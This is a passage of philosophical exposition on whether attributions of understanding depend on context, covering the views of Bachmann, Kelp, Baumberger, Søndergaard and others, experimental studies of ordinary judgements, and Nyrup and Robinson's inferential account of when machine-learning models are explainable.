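Bachmann is more explicit about what a person has to be able to do. He takes inspiration from a theory that knowing something requires ruling out only the alternatives that are relevant in the context. Relevant problems play a comparable part in his account of understanding. A speaker who says that someone understands why something is so speaks truly if and only if that person knows a number of facts about it, knows how some of these facts depend on one another, and can use this knowledge to correctly solve every problem the speaker considers relevant, in a way the speaker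 finds suitable.

The first two conditions are meant to exclude messengers. Bachmann imagines a woman with an urgent problem who gets the solution from a man who is only repeating someone else's words. In her hurry, she may not care what he knows and may say that he understands the matter. But her claim is false, and she would take it back if she found out where he got his answer.

In Bachmann's main example, a man called Martin is walking by the North Sea with his daughter Paula, who asks whether he understands why the sea comes and goes. He says he does, and explains that the moon's gravity raises a bulge of water on each side of the Earth, that the bulges travel round as the Earth turns, and that the tides are greatest on coasts that open onto an ocean. That evening his friend Hank, a physicist, points out several things he left out. The sun also affects the tides, and without it there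 would be no spring tides (unusually large ones) or neap tides (unusually small ones). The tides also slow the Earth's rotation slightly. Martin knew none of this, and says gloomily that he doesn't understand the tides after all.

Bachmann holds that both of Martin's statements are correct. The relevant problems were those Paula might raise on the beach and those Hank might raise in the pub. Martin could solve Paula's but not Hank's. This is close to the calculus case, since Hank could easily have answered Paula's questions as well as his own.

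Requiring a person to solve *every* relevant problem seems too strict. In the fridge example, it would put the threshold at five out of five, and none of the three neighbours would understand the fridge for any purpose. A mechanic who can find all but one of the hundred faults that her customers worry about surely understands their cars. Bachmann could reply that customers who are content with ninety-nine do not consider the last one relevant. But then we would be choosing the relevant problems to fit our judgement that she understands, when they were supposed to explain that judgement. It is simpler to require that she can solve enough of them. Bachmann does allow that a person can understand to some degree while some problems remain unsolved.

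### Knowing enough for the task

According to Kelp, an outright claim that a person understands a thing is true in a given context if and only if she is close enough to his ideal of complete and well-connected knowledge of it. Close enough means that she would succeed, or be sufficiently likely to succeed, at any task about the thing that the context determines, supposing she also had the skills for the task and used them in suitably favourable conditions.

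The tasks can be very easy. Kelp suggests that when people are talking about small children, a child may only need to know enough to answer some simple multiple-choice questions. The supposition at the end of the rule keeps irrelevant obstacles from counting against someone. If Jill has broken her wrist, or a power cut has left the kitchen dark, she can't repair Mo's fridge today. She still understands it, because she knows enough to repair it with a sound wrist and a working lamp. Kelp's rule handles these cases better than Nyrup and Robinson's remark that Mo is right about Jill only if she can actually make the repair.

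Kelp takes a more serious case from Wilkenfeld. Universities in the United States make special allowances for dyslexic students, because these students cannot always do the things that teachers expect of people who understand the material. Wilkenfeld thinks it would be foolhardy to claim that some other task could always bring out what such a student understands. Kelp's rule doesn't require another task, because it says that the student understands the material if she knows enough to do the set task, supposing she had the skills she lacks because of dyslexia.

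Kelp also applies the rule to his all-knowing agent, who cannot draw inferences and so cannot perform any task. Kelp says that the agent fails because he lacks skill, not knowledge, so it is still true in every context to say that he understands everything. Kelp therefore counts drawing inferences among the skills that we are to imagine the person having, and the rule as he applies it does not require inferential ability.

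Applied that way, however, the rule counts far too many people as understanding. Suppose a woman learned the rules of chess this morning and remembers them perfectly. The best move in any position follows from those rules, so if we imagine her with whatever inferential skill it takes to find it, she would beat anyone. By Kelp's rule, it would then be true to say that she understands chess, even in a conversation among grandmasters looking for a coach. The man with the computer textbook would count too, because he knows the facts and would find the broken hard disk if we added the one thing he lacks, the ability to put them together.

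Kelp could answer that these two people's knowledge is poorly connected, so they are far from the ideal. But his rule requires only that they be close enough to succeed once they have the skills, and they are. He might instead use his reply to a technical worry about the rule, which is that giving people new skills could change whether they understand the thing in the first place. He suggests that when we imagine a person with the skills, we hold fixed how close she is to the ideal, and in what way. Presumably this also holds fixed the connections between the things she knows.

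Whether this helps depends on how long they stay fixed. If they are fixed only when she starts the task, the man with the textbook can use his new skill to connect the facts and will succeed. If they stay fixed until she has finished, he fails, as he should. But then Jill also fails whenever she meets a fault that is new to her, because she would have to connect things she had not connected before, and people want someone with understanding precisely to deal with new faults.

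A better amendment leaves inference out of the skills we add. We would imagine the person able to read, write, speak and use her hands, and then see whether she succeeds by her own reasoning. The dyslexic student still passes, since she lacks only a way of taking in or showing what she can work out. The beginner at chess and the man with the textbook fail. The all-knowing agent may also pass without needing to infer anything, since he already knows the answer to every question and how to carry out every repair, and we have added speech and hands. The amended rule therefore requires inferential ability only of people who do not know all the answers in advance, but that includes everyone a context could realistically be about.

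The amendment also suggests that relevant inferences are a better measure of understanding than tasks. Most tasks require both reasoning and other things, such as steady hands and good eyesight, and we have to discount those other things before we can tell whether someone understands. It is more direct to identify the inferences a task requires and test whether the person can draw them.

### More than one condition

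A conversation may also make things other than inferential ability more or less important. *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (Baumberger 2019) sets out four conditions for understanding a subject by means of a theory, which can be anything from a climate model to a history book. The person must be sufficiently committed to the theory, meaning that she is disposed to use it, though she need not believe it. Stronger commitment doesn't improve her understanding, which depends instead on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified she is in accepting it.

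According to Baumberger, the context determines how well a person has to meet these conditions before we can say outright that she understands the subject. We can set either a separate threshold for each condition, or one threshold for commitment and a joint one for the other three, so that strength in one of those three can make up for weakness in another.

Whether someone counts as understanding a subject can depend on whether we set a minimum for each score or for the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committed student scores 0.9 for her ability to use a simple climate model, 0.5 for how well the model fits the facts, and 0.7 for her justification. If she needs at least 0.6 for each, she does not understand climate change, because her model is not accurate enough, but if she needs a total of at least 2.0, she does, because her scores add up to 2.1.

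Baumberger thinks that the importance of each condition also varies. People who want reliable projections of climate change in their region should prefer a more realistic model, even if it is harder to grasp. In a classroom, students' ability to use the model is often more important than how closely it resembles the real climate. The ranking of the student with her simple model and a scientist who can barely handle a very detailed one could therefore reverse, as it did for Mo and Jill.

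Baumberger offers no formula for these weights, and he doubts there can be one that people could apply mechanically. One of his reviewers objected that his account then doesn't settle which of two people understands better when each does better on a different condition. Baumberger replies that we can use some of our intuitive judgements to set the weights and others to test the result, much as a modeller can calibrate a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. This is reasonable as long as the judgements come from contexts of the same kind. For example, we can't use judgements about classrooms to decide how to weigh accuracy for people planning flood defences.

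Morales Carbonell separates two kinds of theory that these examples run together. In the first, every context uses the same function, *P*, to evaluate a person's state of mind, *e*, and only the threshold changes. To say that she understands something is true in a context *c* if

*P*(*e*) ≥ *t*_c.

In the second, the context selects the function too:

*P*_c(*e*) ≥ *t*_c.

For example, one context might require only that a person's judgements be accurate, while another might require that they also be coherent. Morales Carbonell prefers the second kind of theory because he thinks people attribute understanding in connection with some epistemic task, such as answering a question or solving a problem, and different tasks have different conditions for success.

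Morales Carbonell places Kelp's rule in the first group, because the ideal of complete and connected knowledge is the same in every context. In a note, he considers the objection that Kelp's tasks also vary, and says that if the context restricted the range of tasks, the rule would belong in the second group. The fridge example favours this reading, because Kelp can say that Mo understands the fridge in one conversation and Jill in the other only if the two conversations involve different tasks. Kelp's account allows this, since whether a person passes the threshold depends on how she approximates the ideal as well as how closely. Mo's knowledge can therefore be enough for one task and Jill's for the other.

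A defender of the first kind of theory could put every condition that might ever matter into one large function and let the context set most of their weights to zero. Morales Carbonell objects that it would be wasteful to evaluate a person on every condition when only a few are relevant. He also doubts that there is a definite list of conditions, as this approach assumes, because people keep finding new ways to pursue their epistemic goals. He admits that if the weights alone determine which conditions count, the difference between the two theories is partly a matter of how they are formulated.

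On Morales Carbonell's proposal, truth and knowledge might be requirements of particular tasks rather than of understanding as such. He expects a large class of tasks to require truth, and some of these to require knowledge, but he thinks that others may require neither. For example, a sailor might believe that the stars turn around the Earth once a day and use this belief to steer at night. It seems true to say that he understands the night sky when sailors need a navigator, but false when people are discussing why the stars rise and set. If so, whether understanding requires a true representation depends on the conversation.

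That may look too permissive, because if a context can change any of the conditions, it is not obvious why all of them should be conditions for *understanding*. Morales Carbonell notes that someone who recognises only one ultimate epistemic value can require every admissible function to include a condition connected with it. For inferentialists, the common element could be the ability to draw the inferences that the purpose requires, although the inferences that count and the demand for truth may vary with the purpose. For example, the sailor's false belief supports the inference from a star's position to the direction of the harbour, but it doesn't support correct inferences about how the stars' apparent motion would change if the Earth turned more slowly.

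The same idea helps with a disagreement about whether calculation can give understanding. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science whom Morales Carbonell quotes, says that following an algorithm gives relevant understanding to someone who wants to derive a prediction, but not to someone who wants to visualise what is going on. De Regt and Dieks's test, which requires scientists to see the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation, would then be right when the purpose is to visualise but wrong when it is to predict.

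### Several purposes at once

Søndergaard describes someone who knows Ted, a software developer, and Ned, a computer technician. When her computer breaks down, she decides to call Ned because he understands computers better. The next day, while helping to plan an app at work, she recommends Ted, saying that nobody understands computers better than he does. Both judgements seem right, even though both are about understanding computers.

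Søndergaard thinks that even when we are discussing the app, it would be wrong to say Ned has no understanding of computers at all. He concludes that a context gives a weight to each of our interests rather than selecting a single purpose. Repairing computers matters little while we are planning an app, but its weight is not zero. He leaves open how we arrive at the weights.

The simplest way to combine them would be a weighted sum. Suppose Ted scores 9 out of 10 for software and 2 for repair, and Ned scores 2 and 9. If software has a weight of 0.8 and repair 0.2, Ted's total is 7.6 and Ned's is 3.4. Swapping the weights swaps the totals. This gives the right comparisons, and Ned still counts as having some understanding of computers while the others discuss the app. But more than half of his 3.4 comes from his skill at repairs, and it is unclear whether that skill should count at all when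 people are planning an app.

Wilkenfeld offers another way to credit abilities that are not needed at the moment. Someone who can answer more questions about a subject seems to understand it better, even when nobody is asking them. He suggests that a context picks out a *kind* of information, such as information about causes or about proofs, and that a person gets credit for everything of that kind that she can produce. When Mo's fan has failed, Jill's ability to diagnose a coolant leak counts in her favour because it also concerns the causes of breakdowns, while knowing which font the manual uses does not count. Wilkenfeld admits that the boundaries between kinds are vague, and how much credit Ned gets depends on them. His skill at repairs counts in full if the relevant kind is information about what makes computers work, but not at all if it is information about software.

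Weighted sums also have trouble when one person must achieve several purposes. Suppose a hotel on a remote island needs one person to look after its fridge, which is the same model as Mo's. That person must both keep the food fresh and repair the fridge, because no mechanic can reach the island in winter. Mo and Jill can each draw five of the ten relevant inferences, and Rosa can draw six. If the inferences have equal weight and the threshold is five, all three count as understanding the fridge. But Mo could keep the food safe only until the fridge broke down, and Jill would keep the fridge running but let the lettuce freeze. If the hotel instead requires at least three inferences for each purpose, only Rosa qualifies.

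A total is a sensible measure for someone who wants to know which neighbour might be able to help with one problem or another, because a strength in one area makes up for a weakness elsewhere. The hotel needs both kinds of inference from the same person, so it needs a separate minimum for each. Baumberger leaves the choice between a total and separate minimums to the context, and in these two cases the purpose determines it.

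## Whose purposes count, and the case against context-dependence

When Mo's fridge breaks and he says that Jill understands it, he wants it repaired, but Jill may have no intention of repairing it. Any account that ties understanding to a purpose has to say whose purpose counts. It could be that of the person said to understand, the speaker, or whoever judges whether the statement is true.

If Jill's own purposes count, Mo's statement is probably false. All she could want from a fridge is fresh food, and she can draw only one of the five inferences that help with that. That verdict is wrong, because Mo has good reason to phone her.

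Nyrup and Robinson say that the speaker's purposes count. Mo wants a repair, so he is right about Jill if she is able to make one, whether or not she wants to. Bachmann agrees, and complains that Kelp and Baumberger never say whose context they mean. According to Søndergaard, Wilkenfeld also favours the speaker, though he is open to correction. A speaker can take on someone else's purpose. Bachmann distinguishes an inquirer, who raises problems, from an ascriber, who says whether a third person can solve them. Mo fills both roles. Bachmann lets the ascriber ignore unreasonable problems.

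Søndergaard holds that the interests that count are those of the assessor, the person evaluating the statement. He takes this view, called assessor relativism, from John MacFarlane's work on statements about taste and knowledge. Suppose two people overhear Mo. One also wants the fridge repaired, and the other is borrowing the flat and wants to know where to put the fish. The first can correctly judge that Mo's statement is true, and the second that it is false. On the speaker version, both should judge it true, even though the second could not truly say the same words for her own purposes.

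Morales Carbonell combines two of these answers. He proposes that the standard depends on both the task of the person being assessed and the assessor's context. He expects scientific tasks to lead assessors to the same standard, but thinks people assessing someone's understanding of a painting may properly use different ones. An assessor who cannot ask what the person was trying to do has to guess from what the person did. The proposal is hard to apply to Jill, who isn't trying to do anything with Mo's fridge.

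### Wheat and coffee

Søndergaard prefers the assessor version because he thinks it explains disagreement better. A botanist thinks the evolutionary history of wheat helps people understand wheat. A farmer denies this, because the history does not help him grow crops efficiently. Søndergaard thinks they disagree, but neither has to be wrong. On the speaker version, the botanist is talking about what serves botanists' purposes and the farmer about what serves his own. Both statements can then be true, but they don't conflict, just as "I'm hungry" doesn't conflict with someone else's "I'm not".

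A contextualist can reply that the two are talking past each other, which Nyrup and Robinson regard as a common risk when people leave their purposes unstated. If the farmer says that the history won't help anyone grow wheat, and the botanist answers that it still shows where wheat came from, they may find nothing left to argue about. Or they may go on arguing because they have to choose what goes into a course for agricultural students, in which case they would have a real disagreement about which purpose matters more.

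The assessor version is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that neither the farmer nor the botanist is wrong. Each one's statement is false when judged by the other's interests. This gives them something to disagree about, but it means neither can truly say that they are both right.

Søndergaard's other argument concerns retraction. A child knows that coffee is a black liquid from the coffee machine, and that his parents get cranky without it in the morning. He says, "I understand coffee." He would not care that water low in calcium and bicarbonate makes coffee taste acidic. Fifteen years later he loves coffee, and such facts matter to him. When somebody reminds him of his old claim, he says, "I take that back. I did not understand coffee at all." Søndergaard finds this retraction perfectly natural, but thinks contextualists have to call it a mistake, since on their view the child's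 claim was true.

Most of what the man says is no problem for contextualists. On the speaker version, his present interests set the standard, so "I did not understand coffee" is true. Only "I take that back" is difficult to explain. One reply is that the child's claim was false from the start, because knowing where coffee comes from and what it does to one's parents is not enough for any purpose people have when they talk about coffee. Another is that people take back statements for reasons other than falsehood, for example because the statements were boastful.

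Bachmann's example of Martin and the tides suggests that people don't always retract an earlier claim to understand something. Martin tells his daughter that he understands the tides, then tells a physicist in the pub, "I don't understand the tides after all." Bachmann thinks Martin should stand by both claims in hindsight, because he has learned only that his understanding is limited. But "after all" sounds like Martin is correcting himself.

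Nyrup and Robinson use "tall" as a model of context-dependence. A woman of average height who was tall for her class at the age of ten would not now say, "I take it back, I wasn't tall." If people more readily take back claims of understanding, "understands" does not work quite like "tall", which would be some evidence for Søndergaard. So far, though, that evidence comes from one invented example, about a coffee drinker.

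However, assessor relativism also predicts some very strange retractions. Suppose the coffee drinker gives up coffee at forty and now cares only about which of his colleagues are cranky without it. Relative to his new interests, the child's claim was true, so he should take back his retraction. Or suppose Jill finds the leak in Mo's fridge and repairs it. The next morning Mo wants to know why his lettuce has frozen, and Jill can't tell him. He should then judge that his statement about her the day before was false, even though acting on it got his fridge repaired. Søndergaard can soften this result, because he thinks that interests that aren't pressing still have some weight. But Mo's statement seems to have been simply true. For statements that people use to decide whom to call, the speaker version fits better.

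### Whether it is the verb that shifts

Both sides of this dispute assume that the standard for "understands" depends on somebody's purposes. A sceptic can reply that the verb always means the same thing and that speakers leave out part of its object. Mo understands how to use his fridge but doesn't understand how to repair it. Both statements are true in every conversation, whoever makes or judges them. People shorten both objects to "the fridge" and rely on hearers to fill in the rest.

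Some of the contextualists' examples are open to this reply. Nyrup and Robinson's Mo first says that he understands how his fridge works, and then that he doesn't understand the fridge. In the tides example, Martin's daughter asks whether he understands why the sea comes and goes. Bachmann concedes that Martin's "I do" would answer only that question. He takes Martin to be claiming to understand the tides as a whole because Martin then says that he can tell her all about them. A sceptic can say that in both conversations Martin understood why the sea comes and goes but didn't understand the tides as a whole.

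*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) discusses a related point by Berit Brogaard about comparisons between knowledge and understanding. A person could know exactly how any two grains of sand in a desert lie, yet this would hardly seem to amount to understanding. Brogaard replies that this compares knowing *that* the grains lie in a certain way with understanding *why* they do, and the person does not know why they do either. She is arguing against the view that understanding demands more than knowledge, not the view that it depends on context.

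Morales Carbonell gives an example closer to the sceptic's point. Agatha accepts a well-known argument that numbers exist, and let us suppose that the argument does not support its conclusion. Some people say that she understood the argument, and others that she can't have, or she would have seen the flaw. Morales Carbonell suggests that the first group may have changed the topic, without noticing, to certain features of the argument, which she did understand. He offers this as a warning about particular cases. Neither he nor Brogaard uses it to explain away context-dependence in general.

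Even if the sceptic is right, the truth of "Mo understands this fridge" still depends on the conversation, because the conversation supplies the missing words. So this reading competes with a theory of the verb but is compatible with the broader claim that an outright attribution can be true in one context and false in another. It works well for Mo and Jill, who know about different things, but less well when only the standard goes up, as it does between a summer job and a professorship in mathematics. A schoolteacher may accept that a pupil understands why the derivative of *x*² is 2*x* if she can explain it with a sketch of a slope. A committee appointing a professor would not accept that answer to the same question, and would expect a proof from the definition of a limit.

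The sceptic could insist that the teacher and the committee have slightly different questions in mind. But if every difference in purpose comes with a hidden difference in the object, the two theories predict the same judgements, and it hardly matters which we choose.

### Whether only usefulness changes

A more radical opponent denies that the truth of the sentence changes at all. Patrick Rysiew and Jessica Brown have given accounts of this kind for "knows", and Morales Carbonell describes how one might work for "understands", though he does not adopt it. Suppose someone who needs a fridge repaired asks who understands it, and Rosa says that Mo does. Her answer suggests that Mo can repair it. On this view, her answer may be true, because Mo meets a fixed standard, but it is misleading.

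This explains why a true statement can sound wrong, but it has more trouble with denials. If the fixed standard is low enough for Mo to meet, he says something false when he complains, in front of his broken fridge, that he doesn't understand it. If the standard is high enough to make the complaint true, his everyday claim to understand the fridge is false. Either way, one of two remarks that both sound true is false. The opponent can accept this and say that people often say false things to good effect, such as that they are starving. But people who say they are starving will admit, if pressed, that they are only hungry, while Mo would probably not admit that he understands his fridge.

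Another test is whether a speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradicting herself. "Mo understands this fridge, but he can't repair it" sounds acceptable even to someone who needs a repairer, which slightly favours a fixed standard. "Mo understands this fridge, but he has no idea why it has stopped" sounds much worse. Judgements like these are delicate, and an experiment would be better evidence.

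Researchers could give every participant the same description of what Mo can and can't work out about his fridge. Half would read that friends want to know where to put the fish, and the other half would read that friends want someone to repair the fridge. All would rate whether "Mo understands this fridge" is true and, separately, whether it is misleading. In another pair of stories, the sentence would state the question in full, as in "Jill understands why this fridge has stopped". The speaker would be talking either to Mo, who wants the fridge running again, or to an engineer who wants to redesign the part that failed. The three views predict different ratings of truth.

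| View | "Mo understands this fridge" | "Jill understands why this fridge has stopped" |
|---|---|---|
| The verb shifts | Changes with the purpose | Changes with the purpose |
| The object shifts | Changes with the purpose | Stays the same |
| Only usefulness changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |

To test the speaker version against the assessor version, researchers could also give the participants a purpose different from the speaker's.

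### Experiments on ordinary judgements

Psychologists and philosophers have so far run experiments on other questions. Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested whether people require more depth to say that someone understands why something happened than to say that she knows why. They started from an example of Duncan Pritchard's, in which a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy has no idea how wiring could cause a fire. Pritchard thinks the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

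In each of four online experiments, American adults read short stories and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that a character knew or understood why something was so. In the first, 142 people read about Richard, who either had or had not heard that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit. When he had heard this but could say nothing more, people agreed more that he knew why the oddities occur than that he understood why. When he had not heard it, both ratings were low and about equal. In the second, 99 people read about a student who learned more and more about how an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Both ratings rose as he learned, but the ratings of understanding stayed lower than the ratings of knowledge.

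The other two experiments tested whether people use "understands" to pick out experts. In the third, 65 people read about eight characters who had made an X appear on a computer screen by accident. The characters' knowledge of computers ranged from almost nothing to more than anyone else's. Wilkenfeld and colleagues calculated how closely each participant's ratings of knowledge and understanding followed their willingness to consult the characters. When participants judged whether a character would be a good person to ask about a technical computer problem, the average correlation was 0.74 for understanding and 0.68 for knowledge. When they judged whom to ask about simply making an X appear, both correlations were 0.86.

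In the fourth experiment, with 47 people, ratings of understanding again followed expertise more closely than ratings of knowledge did. The correlation was 0.73 when participants judged whether the character could solve a computer problem himself, and 0.72 when they judged whether he would be a good person to consult about it. For knowledge, both correlations were 0.62.

These differences are modest, and Wilkenfeld and colleagues point out that a correlation does not show what attributions are for. They also excluded many participants, including 188 from the first experiment, mostly for failing to finish or for getting questions about the story wrong.

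Another five experiments, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding* by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, tested Kvanvig's claim that a person whose beliefs are true only by luck can understand a subject without knowing about it. The table shows how different kinds of luck affected ratings of understanding, compared with ratings for a character who got the same beliefs in the normal way.

| Participants | How the character came by true beliefs | Effect on ratings of understanding |
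|---|---|---|
| 154 | She saw a hammer shatter a chestnut that the hot anvil would usually have burst first | None |
| The same 154 | She hallucinated a scene that happened to match what was in front of her | Fell to about the middle of the scale |
| 80 | Lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce a man with true beliefs about Mercury | Fell slightly |
| 82 | She happened to pick the only reliable book about the Comanches | None |
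| 98 | She read a book about the Comanches by an author who had hallucinated it all and happened to be right | Fell |

In the remaining experiment, 46 people rated both knowledge and understanding in the two chestnut stories, with much the same results. Ratings of knowledge generally rose and fell with those of understanding. But the hallucinating author did not significantly lower agreement that the reader "knows the history" of the Comanches. This is the opposite of what Kvanvig would expect.

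The experiment with the reliable book has some bearing on the sceptic's view. Each participant rated whether the reader understood *why* the Comanches dominated the southern plains, whether she understood *the history* of their dominance, and whether she knew these things. Agreement was slightly higher when the object was the history. So changing only the object can change people's judgements, but this does not show that hidden changes of object explain the effects of purpose.

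None of the nine experiments varied the speaker's purpose. Participants read what a character could say about Mercury or computers, but not why anyone wanted to know. The results are therefore compatible both with fixed standards for understanding and with standards that shift with the speaker's purpose. After every story in the computer experiments, participants answered questions about whom to consult, so by the second story they may have been judging understanding with computer repairs in mind. If so, part of the link between understanding and expertise may come from a purpose that the questions suggested.

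Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo later found that people's attributions of understanding depend on whether the side effects of someone's action are good or bad, a pattern called the side-effect effect. This suggests that people consider more than what a person can infer. But whether a side effect is good or bad is different from the purpose of a conversation, so the comparison between Mo's friends with the fish and his friends with the broken fridge remains untested.

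### Picking out good explainers

Without such a test, one might try to settle the matter by asking what people need the word for. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, proposes a role for the concept, works out what a concept with that role would be like, and checks the result against ordinary usage. He takes this approach from Edward Craig, who argued that we speak of knowledge in order to recommend good sources of information. Hannon hypothesizes that we say someone understands why something is so in order to pick out good explainers. People want explanations, both to predict and control things and out of curiosity, but nobody can work out every explanation alone.

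A person may understand why something happened but be unable to tell anyone. Hannon imagines Barney, who saw how the milk got on the floor but can't speak or write. Hannon replies that Barney can still explain it to himself, and that we have an interest in identifying people who have good explanations even when they can't share them.

Hannon considers two views of the standard for understanding. It may be fixed, so that if someone meets it but can't help in the context, saying that they understand is true but misleading. Or the standard itself may vary with the context. He doesn't commit to either view, but leans towards the second, because who counts as a good explainer depends partly on the audience. Someone may explain a subject well to eight-year-olds but not to a meeting of experts. He thinks that attributions of understanding would probably serve their purpose on either view.

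He seems right that the function doesn't settle the question, because it can also be used to argue for fixed standards. People pass recommendations on. If Mo tells Rosa that Jill understands fridges, and Rosa tells a colleague a month later, the colleague may want something quite different from what Mo wanted. A fixed standard would keep the meaning of the recommendation the same as it was passed on. But it would not tell the colleague whether to ask Jill about a leak or about storing lettuce.

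It is also unclear whether people are looking for explainers in particular. Mo wants a repair, and he would be happy with a mechanic who could find the leak but not explain it. In the second computer experiment, ratings of understanding followed the ability to solve a problem about as closely as the ability to advise on it. This fits Hannon's view no better than it fits the view of Queloz and Beckmann, who think the concept of understanding serves to find competent people.

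People can make a recommendation safer to pass on by saying more, whichever of these they are looking for. Rosa's colleague would learn what he needs to know from "Jill understands how to repair fridges", even if he had never heard of Mo's broken fridge. The shorter "Jill understands fridges" works well enough as long as everyone who hears it wants the same thing from her.

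## Judging an explanation by the inferences it enables

If understanding consists in being able to draw the relevant inferences, we can judge an explanation by whether it enables its audience to draw them. Nyrup and Robinson use this idea to say when a machine-learning model is explainable. Such a model makes predictions using rules learned from data rather than written by a programmer, so the rules are often hard to state.

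### Explaining as communication

We can say that a chemist explained to her audience why no more salt would dissolve in a beaker, that a graph explains it, or that the saturation of the water explains it. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation* (2016), takes these three uses of "explain" from Carl Craver, who thinks the saturation is the basic explanation and people only pass such facts on. On the communicative view, the chemist's act is basic. She conveys information to help her audience understand something, and her explanation is good if the information would do that.

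Wilkenfeld defended a view of this kind in *Functional explaining* (2014). He argued that an explanation is whatever brings about understanding, under the right circumstances and in the right way. He thinks philosophers overlooked this for decades because they had no good account of understanding. Without one, anything that gives people a feeling of insight might have counted as an explanation. Inferentialists avoid this problem because they can check which inferences people draw, regardless of how enlightened those people feel.

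A good explanation can fail if the audience has conflicting beliefs or finds the reasoning too hard to follow. According to Wilkenfeld, a lecturer has explained something only if somebody's understanding improved, but what she said is an explanation if it could have improved someone's. Sovrano and Vitali, in *Perlocution vs Illocution*, sort definitions of explanation similarly, by whether they concern what the speaker means to do or how the listener reacts. They argue that the choice affects how we evaluate explanations of AI. Nyrup and Robinson judge an explanation by whether the information would help an audience that paid attention and made an effort. This seems right, since a student's inattention doesn't make a lecture worse.

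Some evidence suggests that people judge whether someone has explained a thing partly by judging who understands it. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found that attributions of understanding depend on whether an action's side effects are good or bad, and that judgements about whether someone has explained something follow the same pattern. The pattern in judgements about explanation disappeared when they told participants how well the speaker and the audience understood the matter.

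The communicative view may also help with mathematics. In *Functional explanation in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2019) point out that mathematicians seem to regard some proofs as explanatory and others not, but that no philosophical account of the difference has been widely accepted. They use a basic model of how human minds work to explore the suggestion that explanatory proofs are the ones that generate understanding.

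Franco (2018), in *Speech Act Theory and the Multiple Aims of Science*, argues that a description is meant to be literally correct in any context, while an explanation is meant to convey understanding to a particular audience. He concludes that we have to judge scientists' explanations to nonscientists partly by values other than knowledge. For example, a doctor who reads out every survival statistic to a frightened patient may describe the disease accurately but explain it badly.

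Potochnik argues that the audience even affects which facts explain something. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for others that have not. Suppose two biologists both ask why the bats share food rather than not sharing at all. One is interested in natural selection, and needs to know that a bat that fails to feed may starve, so bats do better if they share and others share in return. The other is interested in how the trait is passed on, and needs to know whether bats inherit it genetically or learn it. Neither answer explains what the other biologist wants to understand. Potochnik thinks that an answer combining both would be worse for each of them, because it would wrongly suggest that the details of inheritance affect how selection favours sharing.

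On her account, an explanation must still cite something that the phenomenon really depends on, so an audience's interests cannot make just any information explanatory. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses tools from cognitive science to develop a formal account, and it also distinguishes explaining from other communication.

### When a system is explainable

According to Nyrup and Robinson, something is explainable to the extent that an explainer can give an audience information that lets them draw the inferences about it needed for the purposes at hand.

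- The *context* is the conversation in which somebody claims that the thing is or isn't explainable. It supplies the purposes, as it does when Mo's friends talk about his fridge.
- The *phenomenon* may be a whole system, a model or a single prediction. A bank might be able to explain why it refused one loan even if nobody can explain its model as a whole.
- The *explainer* may be a person, a person with a software tool that extracts information from the model, or a program that produces explanations automatically.
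- The *audience* are the people who need to draw the inferences. The same information may be enough for an engineer but useless to a patient.
- The *purposes* are what the audience should be able to achieve, according to the people discussing the matter.

Explainability comes in degrees, but we cannot say how explainable a model is until we specify an audience and a purpose. Nyrup and Robinson therefore suggest asking four questions about any claim that a system is or isn't explainable. To whom does it need to be explainable, and why? Which inferences do those people need to draw? What information would let them draw those inferences competently? And who is supposed to supply it?

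Their discussion of a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, shows why the order of the questions matters. Mark Sendak and colleagues, who built the tool, found that clinicians didn't want to interpret the cause of a patient's sepsis, because it wouldn't change the treatment. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. This information would help them infer, for example, that a warning based on incomplete data should be treated with caution. Two specially trained nurses monitored the tool and translated its outputs into actions for the doctors. An engineer who started with the third question might have produced a detailed account of causes that the clinicians didn't need.

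### Five obstacles

An explainer may withhold relevant information, for example to protect a trade secret. Or she may share it with people who don't know the technical terms, such as "optimising" a model for a goal. Nyrup and Robinson call these obstacles secrecy and technical literacy. Both obstacles can arise even if the model is very simple.

A model's own complexity can make it hard to draw inferences about its output. Some models combine thousands of inputs so that raising one can either raise or lower the output, depending on the others. Even the formula *y* = *x*₁*x*₂ behaves this way: raising *x*₁ raises *y* if *x*₂ is positive but lowers it if *x*₂ is negative. A model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs that might interact like this. People could have complete information about such a model and know what every term means, but still be unable to predict even roughly how the output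 would change with different inputs, at least not fast enough to make automating the decision worthwhile.

The remaining obstacles concern how the model connects to the rest of what the audience knows. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate them with an invented system that uses traffic cameras to predict congestion at a junction, J58. Its simple rule is that the more activity there is in a certain group of pixels, the more likely congestion is. They consider three versions.

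1. The pixels are scattered over the images from several cameras.
2. The pixels show the turn-off onto R15, a main road to the junction.
3. The pixels show a car park in a different part of the city.

In the first version, a traffic engineer cannot connect the pixels with anything she knows, such as roads, cars or junctions. The system lacks what Nyrup and Robinson call a semantic mapping. In the second, she can infer that the system works by monitoring traffic on its way to J58, and that it may become unreliable if roadworks divert that traffic around the junction. In the third, she knows what the pixels show but not why a car park should matter to a distant junction. She lacks domain knowledge about how traffic flows through the city. If she learned that the car park belonged to a stadium whose visitors drive home through J58, she could infer that the rule would be most useful on match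 days.

In all three versions, she can correctly say what the system would predict if there were more activity in the pixels. The versions differ only in how well she can answer what-if questions about the traffic. So someone can answer questions about a model's output without understanding why the model works or when it will stop working.

The mapping can also be incomplete. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), Longo, Brcic and colleagues discuss attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's output. If a map shows that a model recognises horses by a copyright mark in the corner of the photograph, people can see at once that something is wrong. But if a map highlights a 20-year-old's teeth to explain why a model classified her as a young adult, it doesn't show whether their whiteness or her smile mattered, so people can't infer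 from the map alone whether the model would still get her age right if she stopped smiling.

The right remedy depends on the obstacle. People who lack technical literacy may need a general introduction to machine learning, while a simplified or approximate description can help when the obstacle is complexity. But a description of the pixels would help the engineer with the car park only if it also included information about traffic.

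### A model that predicts recovery of consciousness

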